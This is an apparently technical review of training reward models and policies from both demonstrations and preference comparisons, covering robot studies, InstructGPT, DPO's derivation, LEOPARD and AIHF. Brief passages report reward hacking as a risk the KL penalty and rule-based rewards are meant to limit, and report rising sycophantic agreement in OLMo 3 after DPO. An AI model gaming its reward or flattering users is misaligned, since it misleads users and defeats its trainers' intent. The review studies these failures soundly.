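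They also developed a variant, called iterated correction, that limits the damage from a poor demonstration. Each question includes the person's own demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and the person ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next question. The researchers tested this with the best and worst of 100 demonstrations they generated. Starting from the worst, the robot learned as much from 10 of these questions as from about 20 ordinary ones in landing and well over 25 in driving. Starting from the best, it learned as much from 10 as from about 15 ordinary ones in landing and about 20 in driving. Comparisons can therefore repair a poor start, at least when demonstrator and annotator share a reward.

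### People teaching a robot arm

Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people, six of them with experience in robotics, to teach a physical Fetch arm the reaching task. Each person used two systems. In one, they gave five demonstrations by keyboard, and the robot learned only from these, using a Bayesian form of IRL. In the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 DemPref questions. In simulation, these amounts of data had brought the two systems about equally close to the true reward.

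The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward and showed participants three attempts by each robot in a changed environment. Participants judged the DemPref robot better at the task and said they would rather use that system again (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to control the arm, so their demonstrations were poor. In several cases, IRL put too much weight on avoiding the box. When the box was closer to the robot than it had been in training, the robot didn't reach for the goal at all.

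Participants didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Some complained about the roughly 45-second wait for each question, which adds up to 11 minutes over 15 questions.

The study shows that replacing some demonstrations with comparisons helped people who were bad at demonstrating. No participant taught the robot through comparisons alone, so the study doesn't show whether the initial demonstration helped. The evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed comes only from the simulations.

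All these experiments also depend on the engineer choosing suitable features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes that earlier work on preferences has the same restriction, because the reward has to be linear in hand-coded features. This limited accuracy in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, where the linear reward model never got its error down to 10%, while a Gaussian process, a more flexible statistical model, kept improving. But Bıyık and colleagues expect that adding demonstrations to a Gaussian process could be difficult.

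### Starting a reward network with IRL

If the reward model is a neural network, the reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of chosen features. The engineer can train the network on demonstrations by IRL, then continue training it on comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys related work on language models, including reward models learned from demonstrations instead of comparisons.

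Unlike DemPref, this method doesn't give the learner an explicit measure of confidence in the demonstrations. How quickly comparisons change the initial reward depends on training choices such as the learning rate and the number of updates.

*Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Bǎtrı̂neanu, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested the idea on two small control problems. Adversarial IRL first learned a reward network and a policy from demonstrations, and both were then the starting point for training on comparisons. Trained programs provided the demonstrations, and the true reward determined the answers to the comparisons.

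In CartPole, the policy has to balance a pole on a moving cart and earns a point for each step, up to 500. In Pendulum, it has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, and scores closer to zero are better. The noisy demonstrations contained about 10% random actions. These are some of the results, each averaged over five runs:

| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
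| CartPole | none | 1,400 | 208 |
| CartPole | 20 expert | 10 | 425 |
| CartPole | 60 expert | 10 | 396 |
| CartPole | 150 noisy | 250 | 11 |
| CartPole | 1,400 noisy | 1,400 | 108 |
| Pendulum | none | 1,400 | −318 |
| Pendulum | 1,400 expert | 1,400 | −558 |
| Pendulum | 1,400 noisy | 1,200 | −332 |

With 20 expert demonstrations, training on CartPole needed 99% fewer comparisons (the thesis gives the reduction as about 93%), and the policy scored twice as high. But Bǎtrı̂neanu also reports that adversarial IRL on expert demonstrations had already reached a score of almost 500 before any comparisons. It had therefore solved the task from demonstrations alone, and the later training may have made the policy slightly worse. Because the comparison stage started from both the pretrained reward and the pretrained policy, we can't tell from the experiment how much the reward contributed.

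The results with noisy demonstrations are more worrying. Even with 1,400 noisy demonstrations and 1,400 comparisons, the policy scored about half as much as it did with the comparisons alone. The comparisons were enough to solve the task from scratch, but not to undo the effects of pretraining on noisy demonstrations.

In Pendulum, demonstrations did not reduce the number of comparisons needed. The scores varied too much, with standard deviations above 300, to show whether noisy demonstrations were better than expert ones. The thesis also gives two different scores for the run without demonstrations, −132 in the text and −318 in the table.

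### Pretraining on bad behaviour

Bad behaviour is easier to record than good demonstrations. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of a policy that acted at random. These aren't demonstrations in the usual sense, because nobody is trying to show how to do the task. Without any human labelling, the researchers gave every recorded step the lowest possible reward, zero, and trained the reward model to predict it.

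The policy then trained on the same recordings and practised for a while before annotators made their first comparison. This produced new behaviour, so they didn't have to judge the kind of failure that the reward model had already learned to score low.

Muslimani and Taylor added this pretraining to four existing methods for learning from comparisons and tested each one on nine simulated robot tasks. A program answered the comparisons. Pretraining significantly improved either the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 cases, and never made either significantly worse. For example, a simulated walker trained on 100 comparisons with PEBBLE, one of the four methods, scored 490 with pretraining and 174 without it. Each case had only five runs, but chance alone would produce at most about four significant results.

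Sixteen people then answered comparisons for versions of PEBBLE with and without pretraining. Seven taught a pendulum to swing up, using 40 comparisons, and twelve taught a pole on a cart to do the same, using 48; three people did both tasks. Pretraining significantly improved the final score or the speed of learning in each task. This is better evidence for reward pretraining than the Fetch study, because people taught both versions and the comparison isolated the effect of the pretraining procedure.

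The reward model apparently needed to learn what failure looks like in that particular task, since starting with low rewards alone didn't produce the same gain. Performance was worse when the researchers set all the reward model's weights to zero, or trained it to predict zero for random numbers instead of real recordings. It was also worse when they left out either the reward pretraining or the policy's practice period.

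Zero was also only an approximate label. In a task with a four-legged robot, a few random steps earned nearly the highest possible reward. The system could correct such mistakes because it recalculated the rewards of all its stored experience whenever the reward model changed. Performance was worse when the researchers kept the old labels at zero. The method failed when they used recordings from a fully trained policy, because labelling those recordings zero trained the reward model to give good behaviour no reward.

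### Good data for whose goal?

All these methods require the engineer to judge the data in advance. In DemPref, the engineer does this by setting β_D. Adversarial IRL treats the demonstrations as the standard to match, and Muslimani and Taylor's method treats the recordings as failures. Bıyık and colleagues leave which demonstrations to use, and how many, to future research.

The judgement also depends on there being one underlying reward. A low β_D can represent a clumsy expert, but it can't represent two skilled experts who want different things. Recordings of failure have the same problem. In one experiment, Muslimani and Taylor wanted a simulated robot to walk, and they pretrained the reward model on its early attempts to stand, giving every time step a reward of zero. This worked about as well as using random attempts at walking, but the goal was always to make the robot walk. Someone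 who wanted it to stand still would have scored the same recordings differently.

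## What does training on demonstrations do for language models?

For a language model, a demonstration is a written answer to a prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce such answers roughly one word at a time, so it is behavioural cloning for text. Later training stages reuse the SFT model and can preserve the demonstrators' preferences after the imitation ends.

### The InstructGPT pipeline

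The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took a method that earlier researchers had used for summarising text and applied it to all kinds of requests. They started from GPT-3, a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict the next word of ordinary text. About 40 contractors provided the human data for three steps:

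1. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of four contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. The policy, starting as a copy of an SFT model, answered 31,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from the SFT model.

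The researchers also used the demonstrations to set the reward's zero point, which was otherwise arbitrary. Before the third step, they shifted all the scores so that the contractors' answers averaged zero.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of a same-sized model fine-tuned only on demonstrations (SFT) 73% of the time. Learning from comparisons therefore improved considerably on imitation alone.

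### How recent recipes differ

Developers of open models now publish their training recipes. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes three stages in *Tülu 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI: SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the last stage, a fixed rule scores the answers, for example by checking the solution to a maths problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the same institute's later models, describes the same order and gains at every stage. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model, however, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, according to *Represented but misread* (2026).

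The proportion of demonstrations to comparisons has also changed. InstructGPT used 13,000 demonstration prompts and roughly 200,000 or more comparisons. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the OLMo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 comparisons.

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with checkable rewards in its R1 models. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists one reward for correct answers, such as code that passes its tests, and another for following the required format. DeepSeek trained the first model, R1-Zero, with only these rule-based rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as avoiding a neural reward model because of the risk of reward hacking in large-scale training.

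But according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the last round of reinforcement learning for the full R1 model brought back learned reward models for general requests, while using rules for maths, code and logic. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* that rules are hard to write for tasks such as translation or creative writing. Checkable rewards have therefore replaced comparisons mainly where an answer can be right or wrong.

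### Supplying the answers

Most of the answers that InstructGPT's contractors compared came from SFT models. GPT-3 itself often didn't produce an answer. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced a list of other story-writing assignments. They chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, but it shows that SFT gives annotators something worth comparing, as demonstrations did in Montezuma's Revenge.

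However, a reward model can be trained without SFT answers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used answers that people had posted on public forums, and counted the one with more net votes as the winner. They trained a reward model on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and tested it on users' choices between chatbot answers. It predicted 62.8% of them correctly, compared with 60.2% for ArmoRM, an established reward model, but did worse than ArmoRM on another test, RewardBench (84.4% against 89.8%). The choice of forum also mattered, since the same number of pairs from Reddit gave only 55.1% accuracy on users' choices. These tests measure a reward model's accuracy, but not how well it trains a policy.

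Other models can also write both answers. In 125,000 of OLMo 3's comparisons, the winner came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the loser from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. Nobody had to judge the answers because the larger model's was assumed to be better. The Atari system's automatic labels relied on the same shortcut, which can train unintended behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled after DPO. Training only on comparisons labelled by an AI judge led to a lower rate than training only on the Qwen pairs.

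SFT also gives reinforcement learning a starting policy that already produces some good answers. R1-Zero and OLMo 3's "RL-Zero" models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. This can work only if the base model sometimes earns a reward without SFT, as it evidently did on these tasks. DeepSeek still added SFT on thousands of long worked solutions for R1, partly to make its reasoning clearer, and reported that R1 performed better than R1-Zero.

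### The penalty for moving away

During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues maximised the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the two π terms are the probabilities that the current policy and the SFT model give to that answer. Here β is the strength of the penalty, not the rationality coefficient of the earlier formulas. If the policy makes an answer ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model, that answer costs 2.3β points. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they move apart.

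The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from SFT models, so its scores are less trustworthy for answers unlike those. Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, β, and asked people to rate the results. Ratings were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor with no penalty or with β = 2.

Reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's scores on some reading-comprehension tests. Even a strong penalty (β = 2), which in this experiment measured distance from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model, didn't restore them. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into reinforcement learning worked much better.

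Recent training with checkable rewards can use a far smaller coefficient. *Through the Valley* (2025) uses a coefficient of 0.0001, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A weaker anchor makes sense when there is no reward model to exploit, but the two coefficients aren't directly comparable because the reward scales and algorithms differ.

### How a tuned policy implies a reward

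The penalised objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. The average becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The policy can't change the first term, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π\*.

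This is the noisy-choice formula from the rug room example, except that each option is also weighted by its SFT probability. The rationality coefficient is 1/β.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one brief and one detailed. The SFT model gives the brief one 80% of the time, and the reward model scores the detailed one a point higher. With β = 1, the weights are 0.8 for the brief answer and 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for the detailed one, so the best policy gives the detailed answer 40% of the time. With β = 0.5, that share rises to 65%.

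Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 is then

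$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the policy directly to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

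In the example, a reward gap of one point means annotators choose the detailed answer 73% of the time. With β = 1, DPO fits these choices perfectly by raising the detailed answer's odds to 2.72 times what they were under SFT. That again gives a probability of 40%, so both methods have the same ideal solution. In practice they can produce different policies, because reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers while DPO learns from a fixed set.

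### Preferences that SFT has already absorbed

Although annotators prefer the detailed answer, the tuned policy in this example still gives the brief one 60% of the time, because the formula multiplies the SFT model's odds rather than replacing them. If annotators were evenly split, the policy would keep the original odds of four to one. DPO also doesn't directly change those odds if nobody compares such answers, although training on other prompts might.

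The implied reward doesn't reveal this preference for brevity. It measures only what has changed since SFT, so at the start of DPO it is zero for every answer. To include what SFT taught, we have to measure from the base model:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{base}}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}$$

The final policy therefore behaves as though it were maximising the sum of two rewards, one from the comparisons and one from the demonstrations, even though SFT never computes a reward. If demonstrators and annotators want different things, the policy is a compromise between the two, and a larger β gives the demonstrators more influence.

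With a β as small as InstructGPT's 0.02, the formula implies that the SFT model's influence is slight. An answer that the SFT model considers a million times less probable than another needs only 0.28 points more reward to become equally probable. But reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that the policy generates. InstructGPT's training produced 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt, so an answer that rare would probably never appear, although the policy could still learn to favour it from similar prompts. The formula describes the best possible policy, so actual training may preserve more of the SFT model's preferences than the formula predicts.

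### Learning a reward from SFT data alone

If SFT data already contain preferences, an engineer can try to extract them as a reward. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with a form of IRL. The reward model learns to score each demonstration above the policy's own answer to the same prompt, and the policy then trains on this reward with the usual penalty. A version that needs less compute uses the implied reward instead of a separate model. It works like DPO, with the demonstration as the winner and the policy's answer as the loser.

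One experiment used only the preferred answers from a set of human comparisons as training data. On new pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected answers a higher probability than the preferred ones. Both of the paper's methods gave the preferred answers a higher probability, also without training on any rejected answers.

The improvement on standard benchmarks was smaller. The method that takes less compute raised a 7-billion-parameter SFT model's average score on six tests from 59.48 to 61.03 in the best of several settings. Self-play fine-tuning, an existing method that Li and colleagues show to be a special case of theirs, reached 61.02. With a smaller model, their best score was 37.69, compared with 37.27 for ordinary SFT. These results support contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers, but they give little reason to prefer the new method to self-play.

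The identity behind DPO also limits what this approach can add. Any policy that gives every answer some probability, including the one SFT would produce, is the best policy for some reward. A completely flexible reward model could therefore fit the demonstrations as closely as SFT does and lead to the same policy. Li and colleagues' example depends on limiting the reward. It starts with three equally likely answers, one of which is demonstrated. SFT raises that answer's probability to 100%, but their method stops at 79% if the reward can range only from 0 to 2β. The benefit comes from keeping the policy closer to the starting model, which helps when that model has already learned something useful that the demonstrations leave out.

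### The reward model's starting weights

In many recipes, the reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a score instead of words. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's reward model this way in their main text, but they write in their appendix that the final version started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets. Starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results, so training on demonstrations first seems to have done little for the reward model. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek reward models that start from base models.

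First training the reward model on a large set of other comparisons makes a clearer difference. Wang and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. They then fine-tuned the largest on three ordinary sets of comparisons, and did the same with a model that had not been trained on the StackExchange pairs. The next table gives the percentage of test pairs each reward model judged correctly.

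| Fine-tuning comparisons | Users' choices, without forum data | Users' choices, with forum data | Maths, without forum data | Maths, with forum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| 100,000 | 65.1 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 78.2 |
| 800,000 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 79.4 | 83.0 |

The forum data helped most when there were few other comparisons, and it helped more in maths than in predicting what users liked. Before fine-tuning, more forum data had steadily improved the largest model's results on questions with definite answers, but not on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because people disagree about things like length.

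Dou and colleagues pretrain a reward model without any human preferences. Their method, POLAR, uses two answers from one language model and one from another, and trains the reward model to score the pair from the same model higher than a mixed pair. This teaches it to judge how similar answers are rather than how good they are. People then rank three answers to each prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best answer as closer to the reference than the worst. During reinforcement learning, the policy is rewarded for producing answers that resemble a reference answer.

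A policy with 8 billion parameters averaged 56.5 across 20 benchmarks before training with POLAR's larger reward model and 63.2 afterward. Removing the similarity pretraining from the reward model lowered the final score to 60.8, and also removing the reference answers lowered it to 59.7. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained. The reward models without this pretraining had been competitive at predicting human preferences, so their accuracy on comparisons was a poor guide to how well they would train a policy.

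Dou and colleagues also ran SFT on the same reference answers. The policy's score stayed at 56.4, compared with 63.2 for reinforcement learning, and two other policies showed gaps of 4.7 and 6.2 points. These results show that a written answer can be more useful as a standard for judging new answers than as text to copy, although they don't isolate the difference between imitation and reward learning, because POLAR had also learned from human rankings and many other models' answers. The standard still depends on who wrote the reference, because POLAR rewards answers that resemble it, whether it is brief or detailed.

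## Is it better to train on both kinds of data at once?

If a learner keeps a probability for every candidate reward, as in the rug room, the order of the data doesn't matter because the product is the same in either order. A neural network keeps only its current weights, so each stage of training can overwrite what the previous stage learned. Joint training uses both kinds of data throughout to avoid this.

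In most published tests, joint training did better than training in sequence. But the joint methods' developers ran nearly all of these tests, usually with simulated feedback or small models. Training in sequence is simpler and remains the usual practice.

### What a second stage can lose

Besides forgetting, Brown and colleagues worry that a learner may never use some of the information in the demonstrations. This can happen if the policy explores too little during the demonstration stage, or if strong regularisation stops the reward model from fitting the demonstrations. They also find it unclear where further information, such as a ranking of the demonstrations, would fit into a sequence.

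Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved that the damage from forgetting can be permanent. They judged a simplified language model by a weighted sum of its two losses:

$$\lambda f_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}$$

For some datasets, training on one loss and then the other never brings this sum close to its minimum, however long both stages run, because a long second stage mostly minimises its own loss, wherever it started. Fernando and colleagues instead choose one loss at random for each training step, picking DPO with probability λ. The gap between the sum and its minimum then shrinks at least as fast as log T/√T over T steps, up to a constant.

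The theorem shows that such datasets exist, but not that they are common. The proof also puts DPO before SFT. When SFT comes first, as is usual, DPO preserves some of the SFT model's preferences, but Fernando and colleagues argue that this can't prevent forgetting, because the two stages use different data.

Comparisons can also become out of date. *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* (2024) gives the example of a robot arm that has to push a cylinder to a target. The arm is already pushing the cylinder in the recorded clips, but an untrained policy leaves the arm far away, so a reward model trained on those clips may score the policy's attempts wrongly. The paper proposes generating extra comparisons that rank the recorded data above the policy's behaviour, much like the Atari system's automatic labels. But an engineer can also avoid outdated comparisons without joint training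 by collecting new ones throughout, as the Atari system did.

### Adding comparisons to adversarial IRL

*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (AILP; Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2023) combined comparisons with adversarial IRL. This is difficult because learning from comparisons requires a reward that stays fixed as the policy changes, whereas the discriminator's output depends on the current policy.

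Taranovic and colleagues therefore train a network φ to estimate the logarithm of the policy's probability of an action divided by the expert's. They define the reward as

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \varphi(s,a)$$

If φ is exact, the policy's probability cancels out of the reward, leaving the logarithm of the expert's probability. Suppose the expert takes an action 60% of the time and the policy takes it 20% of the time. Then φ is log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10, and the reward is log π − φ = −1.61 + 1.10 = −0.51. If the policy also reaches 60%, log π rises to −0.51 and φ rises to 0, so the reward doesn't change.

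The network learns from both kinds of data at once. One loss trains it to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's, and the other penalises it when the reward ranks a compared pair in the wrong order. The second loss was more stable than the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps pushing the two rewards apart even when their order is already correct. But the researchers used only φ as the reward signal to train the policy, because the log π term tended to dominate.

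AILP assumes that the preferred trajectory is the one the expert would be more likely to produce. An annotator whose goals differ from the expert's would violate this assumption.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests an adapted version of AILP that generates traffic for training a simulated driver. The driver's crash rate averaged 0.291 over five runs with AILP, compared with 0.344 when it trained on replayed traffic and 0.378 when the traffic generator learned from a fixed set of comparisons and then stopped changing. AILP's advantage over the fixed generator may not come from training on demonstrations and comparisons together, because AILP also used new comparisons and kept updating its generator.

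### Ranking demonstrations against the policy

Another approach is to turn demonstrations into rankings. In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022), a reward network learns to satisfy rankings between behaviours while the policy learns to maximise the reward. The paper argues for using preferences as well, because even unlimited expert data isn't enough to rank every trajectory.

Brown and colleagues' method, LEOPARD (Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations), also accepts negative demonstrations, which show what not to do. It ranks positive demonstrations above all the policy's recorded behaviour and negative ones below it. Each comparison is a separate ranking of two clips. For every trajectory τ in a ranking, the model calculates

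$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))}{\exp(\beta R(\tau)) + \sum_{\tau' < \tau} \exp(\beta R(\tau'))}$$

where the sum covers the trajectories ranked below τ. This is the noisy-choice formula again, but its options are all recorded trajectories, so nobody has to sum over every possible behaviour. The loss adds up −log P(τ) over all the rankings, plus a penalty for rewards that change abruptly from one step to the next.

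In the rug room, suppose Around is a positive demonstration, Short is a negative one, and the policy has just produced Across. The ranking from best to worst is Around, Across, Short. The next table gives the loss for the three candidate rewards, with β = 1 and without the smoothness penalty. Short has nothing below it, so its probability is 1 and it adds nothing to the loss.

| Candidate reward | Rewards for Around, Across, Short | P(Around) | P(Across) | Loss |
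|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values charger, penalises rug | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Values charger only | 3, 3, 0 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Penalises rug only | 0, −2, 0 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 2.89 |

The negative demonstration is strong evidence against the third reward, which makes stopping short better than crossing the rug.

Brown and colleagues proved that if the total loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, the reward puts every ranked pair in the right order, because a single tied or reversed pair adds at least that much. Of the rewards in the table, only the true one has a loss below log 2. With real annotators, the guarantee will rarely apply, because two opposite answers to the same comparison add at least 1.39 to the loss under any reward.

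LEOPARD repeatedly collects new behaviour and comparisons, trains the reward model until the loss levels off, and trains the policy on the new reward. The demonstrations stay in the data throughout, but LEOPARD keeps ranking them above the policy's behaviour even if the policy has become better than the expert. The Atari system's automatic labels caused trouble in Breakout for a similar reason.

### How LEOPARD performed

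Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each. The tasks were making a robot walk (Half Cheetah and Ant), crossing a grid while avoiding a cliff (Cliff Walking), and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). Programs trained on the true reward produced the demonstrations, and another program used that reward to make the comparisons, with random errors.

The table gives average final scores, using the best of several training settings for each rival method. The first three methods had the same mix of comparisons and positive demonstrations. The last column shows IRL with twice as many demonstrations and no comparisons.

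| Task | LEOPARD | AILP | IRL, then comparisons | IRL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 25 | 1,540 | 1,790 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | −172 | 1 | 849 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −684 | −1,720 | −159 |
| Ant | 2,630 | 150 | −766 | 1,780 |

LEOPARD clearly outperformed both other methods that used the same data. But one of them, IRL followed by training on comparisons, was a weak baseline, since it did worse on every task than IRL alone with twice as many demonstrations. Training on comparisons may have erased what the reward model had learned from demonstrations, or that stage may have been badly tuned. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

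Joint training also can't fully explain LEOPARD's success, because AILP is a joint method too and did worse than sequential training in Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking. LEOPARD had the added advantage of a ranking of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues also left out AILP's initial exploration stage and its method of choosing comparisons, and they chose the amount of feedback based on how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well.

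The Cliff Walking results exclude runs with extremely low scores. This removed two of LEOPARD's 16 runs and seven of the 16 behind the sequence's score in the table, so the exclusion probably didn't favour LEOPARD.

No combination of feedback was best on all four tasks. Brown and colleagues kept the total amount of feedback roughly constant, so adding one kind meant using less of another. Comparisons with positive demonstrations scored best in Half Cheetah, while positive demonstrations alone were best in Lunar Lander and Ant. For Cliff Walking, Brown and colleagues write that the mixture of all three kinds did best, but in their table of final scores it got 514, compared with 883 for positive and negative demonstrations without comparisons. Many of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Comparisons with positive demonstrations did fairly well on every task, so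 they are a reasonable default.

### One reward for a language model

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, object that the usual language-model pipeline doesn't use demonstrations to train the reward model. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), looks for the reward parameters θ that maximise

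$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and α sets the weight of the demonstrations. π_θ is the policy that maximizes the reward r_θ minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. A good reward therefore has to both predict the annotators' choices and lead to a policy that would produce the demonstrations.

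Finding the best policy after every change to the reward would take too long, so AIHF alternates between two approximate steps:

1. The policy trains briefly on the current reward.
2. The reward model raises the scores of demonstrations relative to the policy's own answers, and of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

Li, Zeng and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two equally good answers. Suppose 100 demonstrations are evenly split between them, but annotators happen to prefer the first in 6 of 10 comparisons. Training in sequence multiplies the even odds from the demonstrations by 6/4, so the policy gives the first answer 60% of the time. AIHF pools the data, so its policy gives the first answer 56/110, or 51%, of the time, much closer to the true 50%.

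Sequential training also counts a real preference twice. If one answer is a point better than the other, both demonstrators and annotators choose it 73% of the time under the noisy-choice model. Sequential training multiplies the two sets of odds, so the trained model chooses the better answer 88% of the time, while a model trained with AIHF chooses it 73% of the time. AIHF reproduces people's choices more accurately, but a user who only wants the better answer would get it more often from sequential training.

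In a simulation with 50 possible answers, the demonstrations included only 45. SFT gave the other five a probability of zero, and the next stage couldn't raise it because it only multiplies existing probabilities. AIHF avoided this by learning about those answers from comparisons. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the problem would be less severe.

AIHF also outperformed the sequence on three simulated robots, each tested in three runs with 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons. In Half Cheetah, the demonstrations averaged 11,635 points, the preferred clips in the comparisons averaged 9,434, and the rejected clips averaged 7,226. Only AIHF's reward model learned directly from expert-level behaviour. This supports training the reward model on demonstrations, but the data made the advantage unusually large.

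The language-model test used models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters. AIHF eventually scored higher than the sequence at both sizes, and the larger model also stayed closer to its starting point. But Li, Zeng and colleagues used the same existing reward model to select the 10,000 highest-scoring answers as demonstrations and to score the results. AIHF's reward model therefore learned directly from answers that the scoring model had rated highly, so the test doesn't show whether people would prefer AIHF's answers.

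### How much do language models forget?

Fernando and colleagues tested their approach on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They alternated between the SFT and DPO losses in two ways, either choosing one at random or always training on the one with more room for improvement. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with reference answers from a set of human comparisons. It preferred the sequentially trained models' answers 57% to 66% of the time, depending on how training was divided between SFT and DPO. It preferred the answers from models trained with the alternating methods 84% to 88% of the time.

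On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the differences were small. Sequential training scored about 73%, and the alternating methods scored between 72% and 76%. Two of the six alternating results were below the matching sequential score, although Fernando and colleagues say their methods consistently beat the others on this test. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), which reviews research on forgetting, rates the effect in their study as low, at about 2% on MMLU.

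Adding both losses at every step gave similar results to alternating, but made training up to 58% slower. Alternating computes only one loss at most steps, so it adds little computation. An engineer with an existing SFT and DPO pipeline could therefore try alternating without building a new system.

Changing the data is a less reliable remedy. *CapTrack* (2026) replaced legal training data with the same amount of general data from Tülu 3, for both SFT and DPO. This reduced some kinds of forgetting and worsened others. The study measured the loss of abilities the model had before either stage, so it doesn't show whether joint training would have helped.

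### What theory says for demonstrations first

In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) argue on theoretical grounds for training in sequence. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, first clones the expert, then keeps only policies that behave similarly to the clone and uses comparisons to help choose among them. The allowed distance from the clone is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling the demonstrations halves it.

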